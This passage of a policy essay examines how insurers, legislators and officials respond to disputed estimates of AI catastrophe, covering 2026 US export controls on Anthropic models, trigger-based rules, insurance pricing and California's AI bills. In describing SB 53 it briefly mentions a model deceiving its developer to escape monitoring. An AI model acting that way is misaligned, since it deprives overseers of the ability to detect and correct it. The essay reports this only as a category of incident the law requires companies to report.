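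By 27 June, Fortune (2026) had reported that Lutnick had allowed access for "certain trusted partners". The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The order had lasted 18 days. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said officials had evaluated the risk of diversion that the models "now presented".

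Officials may have had good secret evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether they overreacted. The way they issued the order is easier to criticise. A congressional letter of 18 June described it as a significant new use of export controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the official in charge of those controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). A second agency could at least have asked how much the restriction would reduce the danger.

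### A ban and a principle

The most restrictive US proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw AI that far surpasses humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. A company would break the law by building a system with the listed traits, even if no one could show that it was likely to do harm.

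A $100 billion disaster could not justify such a law by itself. If a ban removed nine-tenths of the danger in the earlier example, it would reduce expected losses by $3.6 billion a year on the pessimist's figures and $360 million on the optimist's. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion in combined annualised revenue by July 2026. Supporters of a ban must therefore rely on the risk of extinction, on which experts disagree most, or on a moral objection to imposing that risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

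The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also began from the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from his office on 30 November 2026, he called on countries to agree to that principle and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A government can adopt the principle without estimating the probability of catastrophe, but it will need to define "control" before it can enforce it.

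The trade publication Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. This order is reasonable if the G20 talks produce something to legislate. If the talks fail and ministers have not said what they would do then, the bill could wait indefinitely.

### Acting too early or too late

The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may advance too suddenly for them to respond in time. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that 96 experts wrote the report and 30 countries endorsed it, so neither concern is fringe.

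Delaying a needed rule and adopting an unneeded one seldom cost the same. If the legislature in the earlier example delays a $100 million rule for a year and the pessimist is right, it loses $300 million in expected savings. If it adopts the rule for a year and the optimist is right, it wastes $60 million. Waiting therefore has the higher expected cost unless the legislature thinks the optimist is at least five times as likely to be right. That threshold falls if the rule is hard to repeal or drives research abroad, because the cost of a mistaken rule then continues after the first year.

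Waiting to write rules is worthwhile only if useful evidence is coming. The 2023 project's results suggest that the experts are unlikely to agree soon, but a legislature can state in advance which findings would make it act. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that people who can't agree on probabilities can still disclose how they would respond to particular evidence. Plans that depend on one forecast tend to fail, either because people reject the forecast and can't agree to act, or because they trust it too much and events turn out differently.

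The $100 million rule shows how such a trigger could work. It breaks even when the yearly chance of disaster is 1%. Evidence changes a person's estimate according to

new odds = old odds × K

where K is how many times likelier the finding would be if a disaster were coming than if it were not. The optimist, at 0.4%, reaches 1% after a finding with a K of about 2.5. The legislature could therefore ask the optimist today which test results would be at least that telling, and write them into the law. The pessimist already supports the rule, so both experts would favour it once one of those results appeared.

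The same method shows when to relax the rule. The pessimist's estimate falls from 4% to 1% after a finding that is about four times as likely if no disaster is coming as if one is. Both sides have a reason to accept a law that tightens on some findings and loosens on others, but if it can only tighten, sceptics have a reason to oppose it from the start.

California's SB 53 contains parts of this design. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review recent evidence every year, starting by January 2027, and to recommend changes to the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. But the legislature has to pass any change, and no finding automatically makes the requirements stricter. The law's incident reports would be a natural source of triggers for stricter requirements. They must cover, for example, any case outside a test where a model deceives its developer to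 escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined their own triggers, capability levels at which they promise stronger safeguards. Mengesha notes that these policies treat each kind of danger separately and mainly govern the company's own decisions, so they offer little guidance on a cyberattack that also disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. Another weakness Mengesha notes is that some policies allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor reaches the same capability level without them.

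Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for a shared list of scenarios. Each plan would state what would prompt action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. Companies might post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act. The proposal is untested, and companies have reasons to resist it, because vague commitments leave them more room to bargain with regulators and keep up with competitors.

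A badly chosen trigger could do more harm than having none. If it goes off too easily, people stop believing it and press for weaker rules. If it is too hard to set off, harm builds up unnoticed. The trigger also needs to be precise. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to prevent a simulated climate catastrophe. When players did not know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. A law that promises to act on "significant evidence of danger" could fail in the same way. Someone other than the companies also needs to control the tests, because a company that would face a $100 million rule after a bad result has little reason to look hard for one.

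Somebody must also decide whether a finding meets the trigger. Bommasani argues that no institution was forming a scientific consensus on AI policy, and proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, do so using methods borrowed from the IPCC. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI, though Bommasani doubted that it would survive American opposition. But Chambers and Melkonyan note that even the IPCC's 2007 report contained 18 different probability distributions for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and no agreed way to merge them. Ruling on whether a particular test result has occurred would be much easier for a panel than agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

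Triggers don't help when the first clear sign of a danger is the disaster itself, such as the release of an engineered virus. For those dangers, the law has to respond to what a model can do in tests, before anyone has used it to cause harm. If tests can't show what a model can do, the legislature has to choose a decision criterion and apply it to the estimates it already has.

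## How to test for overreaction, freezing and discounting

Outsiders can easily check a decision when the decision-maker publishes the estimates and criterion behind it. Insurers and governments have rarely done this for AI, so anyone who suspects that expert disagreement distorted a decision has to infer the reasoning from the decision itself. Four tests can help: calculating the probability a price implies, considering whether the decision would be the same if the experts agreed, checking whether something else explains it, and checking whether a decision-maker who waited or withdrew said what evidence would reopen the decision.

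### The probability behind a price

Suppose an insurer charges $500,000 a year for a policy that pays $25 million after an AI disaster. If its price is twice the expected loss, it expects to pay $250,000 a year, so it is acting as if the yearly chance of a full loss were 1%. In general,

p = premium / (k × limit)

where k is the price divided by the expected loss. A value of p above every credible estimate suggests overreaction, and one below them all suggests discounting. But outsiders rarely know k, and the ratios from earlier examples give very different answers for the same $500,000 policy:

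| Price ÷ expected loss | Source of the ratio | Implied yearly chance of a full loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | Insurers' average price for house damage with an agreed 1% probability | 1.6% |
| 2 | Assumption above | 1% |
| 3 | Florida wind cover, with capital weighted equally between the best and worst cases | 0.7% |
| 26 | All-or-nothing contract on which two models disagree | 0.08% |

Insurers whose beliefs differ twentyfold could therefore charge the same price. An insurer that expects smaller claims could also charge that price, since a 10% annual chance of a $2.5 million loss also costs $250,000 a year on average.

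Comparing an insurer's prices for different limits can put a ceiling on the chance it assigns to large losses. US insurers in the regulated "admitted" market must file their rate schedules with the states, and Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, collected the cyber insurance schedules of 26 insurers in California. Under one of them, a retailer with revenue of $50 million pays $4,964 for $1 million of cover and $655 (13.2%) more for $2 million. Unless the insurer is selling the second million at a loss, it expects to pay out no more than $655 a year on it, so it must think that the chance of a loss reaching a given point in that second million averages less than 0.07%.

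Woods and colleagues automated this reasoning. Their program tried one loss curve after another until the predicted prices came close to the 6,828 filed prices. The curves, averaged over the 26 insurers, imply that the retailer has a 2.3% chance each year of a loss between $100,000 and $10 million. This figure is probably too high, because Woods and colleagues set k at 1, which counts the insurers' costs and profits as expected claims.

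The method fails for losses above the policy limit, because an insurer pays the same whether the loss exceeds the limit by a dollar or by a billion. One insurer offered limits of at most $5 million, but the loss curve that best fitted its prices gave a 0.11% yearly chance of a loss between $1 billion and $10 billion. Losses that large are implausible for a shop with $50 million in revenue, yet they made up more than half of the average expected loss. Specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million, so one could learn almost nothing from their prices about how likely insurers think a $100 billion disaster is.

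Woods and colleagues also assumed that losses are independent, and they could not see underwriters' final adjustments, which are often up to 25% in either direction. Some insurers may also deliberately underprice a new kind of cover to collect claims data.

The nearest thing to a public price for severe AI harm seems to be the 6% to 10% of the limit that insurers suggested to Trout. If k is 2, that implies a 3% to 5% yearly chance of a full loss. The expert panel's 3.9% a year falls inside that range, but only by coincidence, because the panel was estimating the chance of an event anywhere in the world and the insurers were pricing cover for a single developer. If an insurer had to hold the whole limit in capital at a cost of 10% a year, the cost of capital would account for the entire price, and the implied chance would be zero. Catastrophe bonds would be better evidence, since their sellers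 quote a modelled expected loss alongside the price. An AI version, which Trout and colleagues have proposed, would let outsiders calculate k.

### Would agreement change the decision?

The agreement test is whether the decision-maker would have done the same if every expert had given the pooled figure. For example, an underwriter might exclude a loss after two advisers put its probability at 0.5% and 2%. If the underwriter would also have excluded it had both advisers said 1.25%, their disagreement did not cause the exclusion. To apply the test, an outsider needs to know the decision-maker's reasoning, or how they treated a similar danger on which experts agree.

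The answer can depend on how the outsider pools the estimates, so the outsider has to choose a pooling rule before applying the test. The two groups' figures of 20% and 0.12% have a simple average of 10%, but pooling them by the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. The effect of disagreement is also hard to separate from that of limited capital, because an insurer that follows Dietz and Walker needs more capital when its models disagree. A capital shortage counts as a separate reason only if it would remain even if the experts agreed.

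War is a useful comparison because insurers often exclude it, and their exclusions do not seem to depend on disagreement among experts. CSIS reports that shipowners lost liability cover for war risks in the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026, while Iran was using missiles, drones and mines to stop ships. Hardly anyone could have doubted the danger, so insurers evidently can withdraw without a dispute over whether a danger is real. The comparison is imperfect because underwriters could agree that ships were in danger and still not know how many Iran would hit. One war can also damage many ships at once, much as one faulty AI model can harm many customers.

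### What Florida's premiums show

*Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026) comes closer to running the agreement test on real prices. It compares the losses that seven hurricane models predicted for each ZIP code. All seven start from the same storm records, so most of their disagreement comes from the modellers' judgement. Heitfield measured this disagreement as the standard deviation of the seven predictions divided by their mean, and matched it with average home insurance premiums in 2019 and 2021 for 560 ZIP codes, where 76% of Floridians live.

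Some firms revised their models between those years, which changed how much the models disagreed about the same places. Using these changes, Heitfield found that premiums rose where disagreement had grown, after controlling for house prices and average predicted loss. A 10% fall in disagreement would have cut the typical premium in 2021 by 1.5% to 2.7%, or about $50 to $90 a year. If the relationship held that far, halving the disagreement would cut premiums by 9% to 17%.

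This is better evidence than the pricing experiments because homeowners actually paid these premiums and the study controls for the average loss. A higher arithmetic mean therefore can't explain the result, though it could explain much of the surcharge in the 2008 experiment. The lower estimate is safer because it uses only changes within each ZIP code. Still, the study spans only two years and leaves out many rural areas, and the premiums also cover dangers other than wind.

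Heitfield also shows that insurers could charge more for disagreement without disliking it. Florida reviews premiums, and an insurer that wants a higher price can support its request with the gloomiest approved model. More disagreement gives it a gloomier model to choose. The effect depends on how the state limits prices:

| Limit on the insurer's price | Effect of more disagreement if insurers are neutral about ambiguity | Effect if they are averse to it |
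|---|---|---|
| None, or too high to matter | None | Price rises |
| A markup over the regulator's own model | None | None |
| A markup over the model that the insurer submits | Price rises | Price rises |

Heitfield's data can't separate ambiguity aversion from this "cherry picking", because both lead insurers to behave the same way in a market where regulation holds prices down. Comparing states with strict and loose price regulation might separate them. If cherry picking turned out to be the cause, regulators could require insurers to use a blend of the models.

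Disagreement can also raise prices because some insurers know more than others. Heitfield cites a study of wildfire insurance in California by Judson Boomhower and colleagues, who argue that insurers with detailed models compete well in dangerous areas. Insurers with cruder models charge more there or leave, because they fear attracting houses that better-informed rivals have correctly judged expensive to insure. An AI insurer that can inspect a customer's systems would have a similar advantage over one that relies on a questionnaire.

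Heitfield's method would be harder to apply to laws because it needs many places that face the same danger but different amounts of expert disagreement. American states are considering similar AI bills, but their legislators all hear much the same dispute, so comparing the states would provide little evidence about the effect of disagreement.

### Other causes of the same behaviour

An outsider who attributes a decision to expert disagreement also has to rule out other causes that would have led to the same decision without it. The best evidence usually comes from cases where either the disagreement or the other causes changed, but not both.

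| Rival cause | What it can produce | Evidence that it was at work |
|---|---|---|
| Capital limits | Exclusions and low limits | Cover returns when insurers raise capital, though experts still disagree |
| Correlated loss | Refusals and caps per event | Insurers accept customers who use different AI models but few who share one |
| Lobbying | Delayed or weaker laws | Amendments match what companies asked for |
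| Elections | Delay or haste | Timing follows the vote and not new evidence |
| Competition between states | Lighter laws | Legislators act once a rival state has done so |

An outsider needs dated records to use the table, such as reinsurance contracts, lobbying disclosures and successive drafts of a bill. Even if these records reveal another cause, expert disagreement may still have contributed. A lobbyist may succeed because legislators were already unsure whom to believe, and a reinsurer may limit its capital for AI because its advisers disagree.

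Buyers can push prices up too. Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Demand for Insurance*, asked more than 4,000 Americans how much they would pay to insure an imaginary machine that would earn them $5 if it didn't break. Participants saw either a single probability of damage, such as 10%, or a range around it, such as 1% to 19%. They generally offered more when given a range, and for unlikely damage the increase was sometimes as large as the expected loss. A high premium may therefore partly reflect customers' unease about uncertain risks. The participants were individuals with $5 at stake, so the result is only weak evidence about companies buying AI cover.

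### Does the decision name its trigger?

In the trigger test for freezing, an outsider reads the decision and looks for the evidence, date or action that would reopen it. CSIS reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask customers structured questions about how they govern their use of AI, and make the answers a condition of cover. A customer Beazley turns down can at least find out what to change. W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion of "any actual or alleged use" of AI contains no such condition.

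This test needs the least data, often just the text of the decision, but the text can be misleading. An insurer may keep its conditions for changing a decision in private underwriting guidelines. Most business policies also come up for renewal every year, so an underwriter may reconsider an exclusion without having promised to. A decision-maker can also pass by naming a condition that nobody could meet, such as proof that a model is harmless. Passing shows only that the decision-maker can still change the decision for a stated reason, not that the decision was right.

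### AI exclusions

An exclusion has no price, so an outsider can't directly infer the insurer's estimate of AI losses from it. But an insurer that removes AI losses from a policy should lower the premium by whatever it had been charging for them, and the rate filings would show whether it did. If the premium stays the same, either the old price never included AI losses or the customer now pays the same for less coverage. The first explanation is quite plausible, since general liability insurers had not been pricing AI.

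The reasons most insurers give pass the agreement test, because they don't depend on the forecasters. The reinsurer Gen Re is closer to an exception. It argues that much of the AI and cyber "tail", the largest and rarest losses, has no fixed probability and so can't be priced. It illustrates this with a version of Ellsberg's urns.

By that reasoning, an agreed probability would make the loss insurable, so uncertainty about the probability is a cause of withdrawal. But Gen Re overstates this, because Ellsberg's players would pay something to draw from the unknown urn, and nearly all the insurers in the pricing experiments gave a price when their advisers disagreed. Gen Re's examples also include the failure of a model on which many systems depend, which would be hard to insure even if its probability were agreed. Gen Re also describes a case where no probability is available, which differs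 from one where experts give precise but conflicting probabilities.

The evidence supports a provisional finding of freezing when an insurer uses a blanket exclusion, offers no replacement and states no condition for restoring cover. The insurer could overturn that finding by producing its underwriting guidelines. The evidence isn't enough to classify exclusions in general as overreaction or discounting.

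### Silent cover

An insurer that unintentionally covers AI losses and charges nothing for them is pricing them as if their probability were zero. This looks like discounting, but discounting also requires that the insurer ignored the estimates because experts disagreed. Nobody had thought to revise the policy wording, so agreement among forecasters would not have changed it. An oversight better explains why the policies didn't originally mention AI.

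Now that brokers and regulators have discussed the problem in public, each renewal makes it less plausible that an insurer simply overlooked it. An insurer that renews a silent policy in 2027 because, it says, experts are too divided to justify a price would be discounting by its own account. If it gives no reason, outsiders can't tell discounting from competition, because the first insurer to charge for AI may lose customers to rivals that don't. Inferring a probability of exactly zero is also too harsh for small claims, because when an insurer pays for a chatbot's mistake under an ordinary liability policy, the claim enters its records and gradually raises its general prices.

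### California's two bills

A law has no premium, but signing or vetoing it still implies a judgment about the probability of disaster. A governor who cares only about expected cost should sign a bill if the yearly probability of disaster is above the bill's break-even probability, and veto it if it is below.

Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 and later signed Senate Bill 53. Nobody has published agreed figures for either bill's cost or effect, so the figures here are invented. If the vetoed bill would have cost $300 million a year and cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth, the veto implies that he put the yearly chance below 3%. If the signed bill costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance by a twentieth, signing it implies that he put the chance above 0.4%. A governor who thought throughout that the chance was 1% would have made both decisions, so the reversal doesn't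 show that his estimate changed or that the experts had confused him.

Newsom said he objected to the vetoed bill's design, and that objection would stand even if everyone agreed on the probability of catastrophe. He also said what would follow the veto, so the veto passes the trigger test and was not a case of freezing.

The evidence doesn't settle whether discounting occurred. Lobbying, fear of losing AI companies to other states, and an honest judgement about costs could each explain why a lighter law passed after a heavier one failed. Comparing the changes between the two bills with the changes companies requested could show how much lobbying mattered, but not whether Newsom would have signed the heavier bill if experts had agreed on a high estimate.

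### The June 2026 directive

The directive that cut off Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models is the hardest of the four cases to judge. Suppose the 18-day restriction cost the company and its customers $500 million, again an invented figure, and the feared loss was $100 billion. If the order removed half of the danger, it was worthwhile if the chance of that loss was at least 1%. If it removed only a hundredth of the danger, because attackers could turn to other companies' models, the chance had to be at least 50%. Agreeing on the probability of an attack would therefore not have settled the dispute over the order.

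The order formally failed the trigger test, because the government published no steps that would lift it, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the problem. But officials did have some condition in mind, though outsiders never learned what it was. When officials let trusted partners back in, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had yielded "significant progress", as Fortune reported. Three days later the Commerce Department ended the controls altogether, so the decision was not frozen.

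Secrecy isn't evidence of panic either. Just Security explains that the department regularly sends such private letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, and doesn't publish them. The order was new in its breadth, covering every foreign national anywhere. It also departed sharply from the administration's approach ten days earlier, when, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the White House issued an executive order that gave priority to AI-driven cybersecurity but kept regulation voluntary.

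Officials may have changed course because they received alarming evidence, or for reasons unrelated to the models. Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. An order aimed at one company is consistent with that speculation, but also with officials having found a flaw in that company's product. Researchers would need the evidence officials saw, and the results of any tests they ran on rival models, to tell these explanations apart.
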